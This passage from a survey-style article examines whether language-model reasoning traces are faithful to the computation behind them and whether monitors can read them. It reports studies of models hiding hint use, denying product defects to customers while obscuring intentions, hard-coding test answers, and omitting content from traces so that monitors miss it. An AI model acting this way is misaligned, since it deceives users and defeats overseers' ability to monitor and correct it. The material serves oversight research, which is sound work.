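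Training the judges on examples helped, though mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. On the first set of problems, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces, about half the ceiling. On traces that ended in a right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, where the ceiling was at least 0.51. Traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because the model often invents the answer in its last step, so that step is a good guess.

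These judges were language models, not people, and most of the traces came from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with its reasoning mode off. The measure also differs from what a reader might mean by importance. A capable model would reach 408 from any point in the multiplication example, so every line would have zero importance, even in case A, where the model computes through the written steps. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero. They regard this as informative because the step didn't make the answer any more likely.

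They also used their measure to compare traces produced with and without a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time with its reasoning mode on, 100 stories and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did. A trace can therefore mention the hint, and so pass a test of disclosure, without containing any step that noticeably changed the outcome.

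### Research that relies on traces

Researchers are readers of traces too, and many of them build on what they read. The survey by Barez and colleagues covered the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that had a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. For each paper, a program collected the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and the sentences around words to do with interpretability, explanation or transparency. GPT-4o then assigned the paper to one of five levels:

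| Level | What the paper does with the trace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim that it explains the model |
| 1 | Mentions interpretability only as framing |
| 2 | Shows it to people as an explanation, but builds nothing on it |
| 3 | Uses it in a method as an account of the model's computation |
| 4 | Relies on it for safety, oversight or deployment |

GPT-4o had to separate the top two levels from the rest by identifying which of a paper's claims would be false if traces did not reflect the computation. Papers at level 3 (18.6%) and level 4 (3.1%) made up the 21.7% that depended on accurate traces. The share was similar for medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37), and lower for law and finance (3 of 13). The overall share did not fall over the period, even as evidence against faithfulness accumulated.

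The total of 21.7% is probably too high. The instructions to GPT-4o gave "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as an example of level 3, but a developer can reward valid steps because they lead to better answers, whether or not they describe what happens inside the network. When Barez and colleagues rated 100 of the papers by hand, they were within one level of GPT-4o for 80. They rated 10 papers below level 3 that GPT-4o had rated 3 or 4, mostly because these papers used traces in a method without claiming that they explained anything. If GPT-4o rated about 22 of the 100 papers at level 3 or 4, as it did in the full survey, nearly half of those ratings were doubtful.

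The researchers ran further checks, some by hand, on the papers in medicine, robotics, and law and finance, so those figures may be more reliable. The groups are still small, however. If the 35 medical papers are treated as a random sample, the true share could be between about 26% and 56%. Even if the overall figure were halved, about 100 papers would have a method or a safety argument that fails if traces don't reflect the computation.

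### The old warning about convincing explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than one that convinces nobody. This matters less to someone who reads a trace only to check the answer. They can verify that 17 × 20 is 340 regardless of how the network computed it, and they can find mistakes in the trace. Raw traces also seem less persuasive than arguments written to persuade.

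The concern that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful applies more strongly when a person reads a trace to find out why the model gave its answer. A trace reads like someone thinking, whereas a heat-map over the words of a film review does not. A trace can also affect the answer, which gives readers a reason to trust it that they don't have with a heat-map. But they can't tell from the text how much to trust it, and models used as judges also did badly at identifying the important steps.

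Many users see summaries and final explanations instead of the raw trace. Developers intend those texts for readers, so the 2020 warning applies to them much as it did before.

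## Definitions of faithfulness proposed for long traces

A reader can't judge faithfulness from the text of a trace, so researchers need a definition they can test another way. They have proposed several, and the same trace can be faithful under one but unfaithful under another. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sort the existing measures by what researchers change: the trace, the prompt, the network's weights, or nothing. They also warn that in research on hallucination, "faithfulness" often means that an output agrees with the user's input, which is a different property.

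*LIFT* (2025) has one of the simplest definitions, under which a trace is faithful if the model's answer causally depends on its steps. With q for the question, t for the trace and a for the answer, each step gets a score:

faithfulness of a step = log p(a | q, t) − log p(a | q, t with that step changed)

If changing "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78" lowers the probability of 408 from 0.9 to 0.3, the step's score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) counts a model's thinking as faithful only if it is both "procedurally correct" and causally connected to the answer.

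### Agreement with a correct chain and response to intervention

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, compared two definitions on a task simple enough to state both exactly. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic with one written step:

a × b − c → d − c → o

Here d is the product of a and b, and o is the final result. Half of the examples use a plus sign instead of the minus. All results wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so one correct chain is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

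Under the consistency definition, a model is faithful if it writes the correct step and the correct answer for every prompt. The intervention definition is about what happens when a tester replaces the written step. A model reasons stepwise if

answer(prompt, step) = the correct result of the step, for every prompt and step

and it skips the step if

answer(prompt, step) = the correct result of the prompt, for every prompt and step

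If the tester changes 18 − 19 to 30 − 19, a stepwise model answers 11, and a model that skips the step still answers 96. To be perfectly faithful under this definition, a model must reason stepwise and write the correct step for every prompt. Such a model also meets the consistency definition. The reverse isn't true, because a model could work out the answer from the prompt and write a correct step that it never uses.

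Wang, Alazali and Zhong then added noise to the training data by sometimes putting a random number in the prompt or in place of d, while leaving the final answer unchanged. With clean data, a model could have answered perfectly from either the prompt or the written step, and the trained models used the step. They kept using it until the noise in the steps passed a threshold, after which changing the step affected the answer much less. Wang et al. propose that training favours simple rules, and answering from the step takes only one operation, while answering from the prompt takes two. Models also tolerated noisier steps when the prompts contained three operations, which supports this explanation.

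A model's reliance on its steps could also disappear during training. When 1% of prompts and 10% of steps contained noise, a model first learned the format, then reasoned step by step, and finally skipped the step. In between, it gave nearly equal probability to every number whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Wang, Alazali and Zhong see this as a primitive kind of self-checking.

These models had three layers and wrote one step, and the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning. The result is still a warning that a model that starts out computing through its steps can stop doing so while its training loss keeps falling. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also rewards right answers that follow wrong steps, so it might have a similar effect, but that would need testing.

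A model may restore a deleted step from memory. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe how Tutek and colleagues addressed this by making a model unlearn a single step of its trace and then checking whether the answer changed. This tests whether the model uses the fact in that step, but not whether it got the fact from the written step.

### Causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Roughly, such an explanation describes a simpler program whose parts match parts of the network and have the same effects.

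*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. To test this, a researcher picks a place in the network that might store x + y, then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 6. The researcher then repeats the first run, but with the vector at that place copied from the second. If the place stores x + y, the network should now add 9 and 3 and return 12. If it stores only x, the network should return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

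Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. For the hypothesis to be right, the following must hold for every pair of inputs a and a′, and a similar equation must hold for the stored value of z:

program(a, with x + y taken from a′) = network(a, with the vector taken from a′)

A swap changes what the network does next, whereas a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a formal version in which the match must hold for every input and intervention. A trained network may meet this only in part, so researchers also report the share of swaps that give the predicted result. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this score to GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers.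 The best description of the first four layers was that the network hadn't added anything yet. Such a score makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended in 2020.

A trace can take the place of the simple program. The three lines for 17 × 24 describe a program that computes 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and adds the results. A tester could run the model on 13 × 24 and copy its internal vector for the first product into the run on 17 × 24. In case A, where the model computes through the written steps, the copied product is 13 × 20 = 260, so the total becomes 260 + 68 = 328. In case D, where the network computes with 357 and 51 while the trace shows 340 and 68, the copied product is 13 × 21 = 273, so the total becomes 273 + 51 = 324. The swap therefore distinguishes two cases that respond identically to edits of the written numbers.

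However, the result depends on where the tester makes the swap. If they replaced the vector for the written 340 before the network decoded it, case D would give 328 too. So a definition based on causal abstraction also needs a rule for which part of the network corresponds to a written step.

### The four conditions of Barez and colleagues

Barez and colleagues break their definition down into four conditions, which they call "jointly necessary".

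| Condition | What it requires | How a trace for 17 × 24 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer | The model answers 408 even if the second line denies that 17 × 4 is 68 |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | The model settles on 408 first and writes the lines to justify it |
| Completeness | The trace discloses all the critical causes | The trace leaves out the friend's remark that led to 408 |
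| Soundness | The reasoning is correct by the standards of its field, such as logic or law | The second line gives 17 × 4 as 78 |

Barez and colleagues use the conditions to classify failures by how researchers can detect them. When a model rationalises a hinted answer, its trace violates relevance, dependence and completeness, and researchers can detect this by changing the prompt. When a model silently corrects a mistake, the trace violates relevance, completeness and soundness. A careful reader can notice this without access to the model, for instance if the trace calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 but later uses 13 in a sum. A hidden shortcut may violate only completeness, so the text can be coherent throughout. Barez and colleagues think researchers can detect this failure only by examining the inside of the network.

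None of the four conditions clearly excludes case D. Every line matters to the answer, the answer depends on the lines, the arithmetic is correct and the trace omits no outside factor. But the numbers don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. One could stretch completeness to cover this, since the trace never mentions 357 or 51. The overall definition excludes case D more directly, because Barez and colleagues also require a correct description of how the causes relate to one another.

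### Dependence between steps

A reader of a long trace forms a view of which steps support which. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, base their definition on these relations between steps. Their graph links each step to the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question. In the trace for 17 × 24, the first two lines follow from the question alone, the third line needs both of them, and the answer needs only the third.

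They then compare the graph with how the model's predictions depend on earlier steps. In the formulas below, I is conditional mutual information, and the sums run over all the steps and the final answer:

D₁ = sum of I(step; other earlier steps | question, supporting steps)

D₂ = sum of I(step; supporting steps | question)

unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the dependence that the graph explains, and D₁ is the remaining dependence. If the model's second line depended heavily on the first, this would add to D₁, because 17 × 4 doesn't follow from 17 × 20.

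To check the measure, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B questions it had already answered. The new prompt included the model's earlier answer with an expert's endorsement, and an instruction not to mention it. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. When the prompt contained a secret outline of the reasoning instead, unfaithfulness rose across the whole trace, by between 0.8 and 6.9 percentage points. The measure rose as expected, but most of the increases are too small to reveal a hidden influence in any single trace.

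One reason to expect weak results is that both D₁ and D₂ take the whole question as given, so an influence that passes directly from the prompt to the answer, like the friend's 408, adds to neither. It can change the score only by also changing how the steps depend on one another. In case B, where the network recalls 408 from the question, the answer depends on hardly any of the steps, so the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers and means little.

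Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. We would expect this if faithfulness and correctness are separate properties, but a poor measure of faithfulness would give the same result. The models weren't reasoning models, and Qwen3-30B's responses averaged between about 390 and 930 tokens, so the method is still untested on traces of many thousands of tokens.

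### Agreement between internal states and text

Other researchers compare the text with the network's internal activity. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this for individual traces, on the grounds that testing whether traces generally affect answers can't establish whether a particular trace is faithful.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, call a trace faithful when it consistently reflects how the model computes the relevant information internally. To compare the whole trace with the model's internal states, they use the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector in a given layer makes the model more likely to write later. They apply it at the ends of sentences and clauses, which produces a grid of readings by layer and position.

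They then compared pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, to find words whose readings differed. Faithful traces tended to have stronger readings for words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier trained on these patterns averaged about 74% balanced accuracy over two models and five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing and about 65% for the best rival method for each model. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 62% on difficult biology questions to 88% on questions with misleading hints.

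The experiment departs from the definition because Wang, He and colleagues fed the same existing traces to both models and recorded each model's internal states as it read them. At most one of the two models can have written any given trace, so many of the recorded states come from a model reading text it didn't write. The classifier may have learned to recognize the internal states of a model reading unfaithful text, which could be useful but isn't evidence about the computation that produced the text. The classifier also depends on labels from other methods.

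*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead tests whether the model relies on the same internal features when it answers directly as when it answers after a trace. This makes sense if the trace is supposed to explain the direct answer, but less so for a reasoning model on a hard problem, because a model that computes its answer through the steps should use different features from one that has to answer at once. Case A might therefore do worse on this test than case B.

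### Verdicts on the multiplication example

The table applies the main definitions to the four cases. For case B, the assumption is that the model ignores both the trace and the friend. For case C, the assumption is that the model chooses 68 to fit the friend's 408, and that later passes add the written 340 and 68.

| Definition | A: computes through the steps | B: recalls 408 first | C: fits the steps to the friend's 408 | D: computes with 357 and 51 |
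|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a correct chain | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| Causal dependence | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| Stepwise response to intervention | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| Disclosure | Faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Four conditions | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful on a broad reading of completeness |
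| Graph of supporting steps | Faithful | No clear verdict | Probably faithful | Faithful |
| Agreement with internal states | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

The last row describes an ideal test of the definition, and nobody has shown that the existing classifier would give these verdicts.

A tester can't distinguish any of these cases by reading the trace, so they have to experiment. Changing 68 to 78 in the trace can expose case B, because a model that ignores the trace still answers 408. However, a model that silently corrects the mistake also answers 408.

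For case C, the tester can change the friend's number to 418 and see whether the model writes 78 to match. But a model might copy suggestions that look right and reject those that look wrong. It would then pass this test even though it had copied the correct 408.

No text test can distinguish case A from case D. Such a test shows only what the model writes after a given text. The two shifts of 17 in case D always cancel out, so the two models would respond identically to every edit.

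### What the definitions keep from 2020

Any definition that relies only on text keeps something like the model assumption, that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. Agreement with a correct chain depends on it most, because the tester infers the process from ordinary outputs alone. Interventions on the trace expand the range of inputs that the tester compares, but models that respond alike still get the same verdict. The graph measure has the same limitation because it uses only the model's probabilities for text. Causal abstraction and other definitions based on internal states avoid the assumption, because two networks with identical outputs can contain different steps.

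The hint test for disclosure still relies on the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The tester asks almost the same question twice and treats a changed answer as a sign that something different caused it. The classifier of Wang, He and colleagues relies on a related idea, that traces with similar internal patterns are similarly faithful.

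*LIFT* keeps part of the linearity assumption by scoring each step separately. Causal relevance does the same if researchers test it by negating one step at a time. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the assumption because their graph allows several steps to jointly support another.

### Whether output tests measure only self-consistency

The limits of text tests had already led Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) to argue, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, that the usual tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and still produce consistent outputs. The paper compares such a test to a long police interrogation, in which a suspect who hasn't yet contradicted himself may still do so, and a test of the network's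 internals to a lie detector.

The existing tests gave widely different results when run on 11 open models and five tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, the share of LLaMA-2-7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others. The edits hardly affected its output, which counts as faithful when the answer is supposed to stay the same and as unfaithful when it is supposed to change. The tests can't all be measuring the same property, although some might still measure different aspects of faithfulness.

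Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. They are careful to call this self-consistency as well. Case C would probably score well on CC-SHAP, because the friend's 408 contributes to both the trace and the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is strongest for post-hoc explanations. If editing a reasoning trace changes the answer from 408 to 418, the test has shown that the text affects the computation, which is more than comparing two statements would show. But it hasn't shown what the numbers mean inside the network, so Parcalabescu and Frank are right that the test falls short of faithfulness.

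They describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, but this is doubtful too. A model might reason differently about two wordings of a question and reach contradictory answers, and each trace could still accurately report the reasoning behind its answer.

Several later researchers accept the limitation and use output tests anyway. Han, Lee and Do call their *RFEval* definition a "behavioral proxy", since a complete account of the network's activity would be incomprehensible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), on models that control robots, distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions to establish that the trace affects the action, from behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from traces alone. It considers the mechanistic kind generally impractical to train for directly and rewards a looser proxy. *Position* (2026)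 likewise treats existing measures of faithfulness as forms of self-consistency and recommends training models on them. Such training could make traces more accurate or only more self-consistent, and the same tests couldn't show which had happened.

### Whether a faithful trace has to be sound

Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly. But they also include it among the conditions that are jointly necessary, because people sometimes want a model whose actual reasoning is sound enough to learn from. Other definitions require soundness more clearly. In a scheme by Xu and colleagues, as described by Wang, Yu and colleagues, a trace is faithful if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and unfaithful if only the answer is.

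Suppose a model computes 17 × 4 as 78, writes that down and answers 418. If the definition of faithfulness includes soundness, this accurate trace is unfaithful, and the model could improve its score by writing 68 while still using 78 internally. The definition would also rule out any faithful explanation of a faulty argument, although wrong answers are often the ones that most need explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg excluded correct answers from tests of faithfulness for much the same reason.

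So it is better to treat soundness as a separate property. A hospital may well want traces that are both faithful and sound, but it needs to know which of the two is missing. A faithful but unsound trace shows that the model's reasoning needs fixing, whereas any faults in the model would not be revealed by a trace that is sound but unfaithful.

### The comparison with human explanations

Another objection is that people don't meet this standard either. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions, which psychologists call confabulation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a shopper who lists logical reasons for choosing a product when subtle cues in the surroundings influenced the choice. They also mention studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, in which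 the hemisphere that controls language would explain actions that the other had started, without access to the real cause. If courts and hospitals accept human explanations despite this, it may seem unfair to expect more of a language model.

The first of Barez and colleagues' three replies is that people in critical jobs face other checks, such as documents and licensing, while a model's trace is often relied on without any. This is a good argument against relying on a trace alone, but it doesn't establish that the trace must be faithful, because a hospital could add checks on the model's answers instead.

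Their second reply is that people aren't normally trained to separate their real thoughts from what they say, whereas developers can train a model to do this, even by accident. People do learn to hide their motives, so the contrast isn't absolute. But the difference is still real, because a developer can apply the same pressure over a huge number of training attempts and then distribute the resulting model to millions of users.

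The third is that it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will, while researchers may inspect a network, so matching the network's text to its computation is a feasible goal. But inspecting a network is still difficult. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed methods often scale poorly and that the efficient ones give only coarse or correlational results.

The comparison also fits post-hoc explanations better than reasoning traces. Nisbett and Wilson's finding is about people's explanations of their decisions, which resemble the reply a model gives when a user asks how it got 408. A reasoning trace is more like a person working through a sum on paper. People's tendency to confabulate is therefore a reason to expect errors in a model's post-hoc explanations, but weaker evidence about how accurate a trace can be.

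## Monitorability as a criterion in place of faithfulness

A company that lets a model manage its files wants to know whether the model is about to delete something it shouldn't, and may not care whether the trace reflects every step of the computation. Some AI safety researchers therefore suggest judging a trace by its monitorability rather than by whether it matches the computation. A trace is monitorable if an observer can learn from it what the observer needs to know. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model, which reads the trace and flags suspicious cases for software to block or a person to review.

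*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) adopts this definition and distinguishes three kinds of property. In the multiplication example, an observer might want to know whether the friend's remark affected the answer (influence), whether the model split 24 into 20 and 4 (process), or whether the answer is wrong (outcome). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, so that a monitor can also use a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence.

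Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases passed

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and passes 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, although it never misses a bad case. By this measure, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did better with the trace than with the model's actions alone, and longer traces were typically more monitorable.

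### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be monitorable. The first, necessity, is that a transformer can't complete a long enough series of dependent steps without writing some of them down. If the most dangerous actions require extended reasoning, and models continue to reason in ordinary language, a monitor should be able to see some of that reasoning. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

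These two reasons justify different conclusions when a monitor finds nothing. If a harmful plan had to appear in the text in readable form, a harmless-looking trace is good evidence that there was none. If the model merely tends to write its plans down, the same trace is weak evidence, because the model may have planned without writing. Korbak and colleagues think that monitoring based on this propensity can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they don't consider it generally robust. They also couldn't determine how much each reason has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The worst harms may not require much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks.

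### Unfaithful but informative

Suppose the friend suggests 418 and the model, which can easily multiply 17 by 4, writes "17 × 4 = 78" and answers 418 without mentioning the friend. The trace is unfaithful because it omits where the answer came from. But a monitor that sees both the question and the trace has good reason to suspect copying, because the model made exactly the mistake that leads to the friend's number.

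METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found evidence of this kind in a 2025 study. The study used both simple hints and hints that took several steps to work out. When a hint was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning, the trace nearly always showed the model working it out. When a model used a hint without admitting it, a judge could often still tell from the trace that it had done so.

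The study is good evidence that traces shouldn't be dismissed for failing simple hint tests. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour in general, because the researchers planted the hints and knew what to look for.

### Faithful but uninformative

Bürger and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details. The model may need a trace to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, and may then be able to take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. The trace could describe the conversions accurately, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about how age affected the diagnosis.

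To look for such cases in real models, Bürger and colleagues compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a particular detail about the patient in the prompt:

R = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

monitorability = share of traces that disclose the influence ÷ R, up to a maximum of 1

The share is calculated only over traces that led to the correct diagnosis. If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, R is 0.2, so the detail must have helped to produce at least a fifth of the correct answers. If only 2% of the traces for the correct answers disclose that the detail helped, monitorability is 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.1.

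They then kept only the cases in which the model would have given the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without writing a trace. This excludes case B of the multiplication example, in which the model already has its answer and writes a trace to fit it. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the remaining correct answers, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never disclosed either influence.

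So a task can require a trace without requiring the model to write about the factor that interests the monitor. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example with the patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make in one pass |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert units in writing, but can take age into account separately |
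| 2 | Processing the factor | Age has its effect by subtly biasing the written reasoning |
| 3 | A run of consecutive passes mainly about the factor | The model has to reason about age at length |

They found failures at the first three levels. They expect traces to become monitorable at level 3 if the run is long enough. They think an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitors performed almost perfectly, was at this level. METR's complex hints probably were too, since a model needed many passes to work them out.

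The diagnosis result is limited to four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, and to a task that was a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour. The omission also does little harm if the doctor already assumes that a diagnosis depends on the patient's sex. An undisclosed influence of sex on a hiring decision would be much more serious, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a trace would be more likely to reveal it.

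### Legibility and coverage scores

A developer who wants to track monitorability across many models needs a method that takes less work than running a separate experiment for every property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes having a language model grade each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, which has to be in the user's language. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. For coverage, a row of dots scores 0 and a complete proof scores 4, even if the proof is in a language the user can't read.

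They grade only correct answers to hard problems. On an easy problem the model might not have needed the trace, and a poor trace for a wrong answer might only show that the model was confused. To check the grader, they damaged good traces by replacing words with nonsense or removing important steps, and the relevant score fell each time. They then graded five reasoning models and expressed the averages as percentages of the maximum:

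| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed hints only 39% of the time in Anthropic's tests, scores above 98% on both scales. The results don't conflict, because coverage requires the trace to contain enough reasoning to reach the answer, and a model can do this while omitting something else that influenced it. Emmons and colleagues say they aren't measuring faithfulness. Under their grading, the three lines for 17 × 24 would get full marks in all four cases.

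The scores are most useful as a warning to developers, since a sharp fall between two versions of a model would show that something had gone wrong with the traces. But a score of 99% doesn't show that a monitor would catch misbehaviour, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for models that are trying to avoid detection. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a strong language model that may easily follow text that many users would find difficult.

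### How much a trace reveals about the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) treat a trace as an intermediate result that training shapes for the task. A monitor uses the trace for a different purpose, so the trace may not contain what the monitor needs. They therefore train models to write traces that carry more information about the output. They aim to increase the conditional mutual information I(a; t | q), which is the information about the output a that the trace t provides beyond the prompt q.

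To estimate it, they sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and compare how probable an output is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all of them:

reward = [log P(a | q, t) − log(average of P(a | q, tₖ) over all the sampled traces)] ÷ length of a

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and almost 0 after three others. The average over the four traces is 0.2, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the reward is 0. This would happen with 17 × 24, because a capable model would answer 408 after almost any trace. A trace can therefore be perfectly legible, have full coverage and carry no information about the output.

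A model could increase its reward by inventing a private code in which particular words reliably came before particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also concentrate the training on the less informative traces, because the average could be high even if some traces were very poor. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

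They tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces worse. One had learned to deny product defects to customers and to make its intentions harder to see in the trace. After training with the method, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant cases, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In another test, training GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter traces had lowered its combined legibility and coverage score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

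These improvements are large, but the researchers had chosen the models because their traces were poor. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without a history of poor traces, but the improvement was smaller. Part of the improvement in the customer-service test came from a welcome change in behaviour, as the model denied fewer defects, so the training did more than expose what the model was already doing.

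Anwar and colleagues separate three ways in which monitoring can fail:

1. The trace lacks the information needed to predict the behaviour.
2. The trace contains the information, but people and other models can't easily understand it.
3. The trace states the information clearly, but the monitor still makes the wrong prediction.

Their training targets the first. Legibility scores concern the second, and a better monitor might fix the third without changing the model that wrote the trace.

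They also checked whether more informative traces were more faithful, dividing faithfulness into causal influence and agreement. To measure influence, they cut traces short and recorded how the probabilities of the outcomes changed. A language model judged whether the output agreed with the trace. Both measures increased in the customer-service test and in a coding test, where the model had often described a general solution and then written a program that hard-coded the answers to the tests. On three sets of harmful requests, causal influence didn't increase, although monitors' predictions improved and it became less common for the model to write a plan to comply with a request and then give a safe answer.

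A trace's faithfulness and the information it gives about the output often improve together, but one can improve without the other. The difference matters most when asking what influenced the output. A trace that omits the friend's remark can still predict the answer perfectly, so this training does not directly reward the model for disclosing where the output came from.

### The necessity premise in late 2026

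Much of the confidence in monitoring depends on models needing to write their reasoning down, and that premise is weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Models reason better without a trace as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

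This is awkward for developers, because predicting text better is a main aim of the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Models tested earlier had managed only problems that would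 take about 6 minutes or less. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, though they still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

The 40-minute figure is a rough estimate of difficulty. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with the caveat that the model was close to the test's maximum score. The researchers who built that test had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Even the low end of the new range is well ahead of that.

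In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but by September its documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack quoted this passage and also quoted Korbak, who was by then at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now".

A task that takes a skilled person several days probably still requires a model to write a great deal, which a monitor can read. But a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can presumably also make many simpler decisions that way, including some harmful ones. Monitoring those decisions now depends on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Anwar and colleagues observe that current models usually do, even those that can hold information back when instructed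 to, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Whether a monitorable trace explains anything

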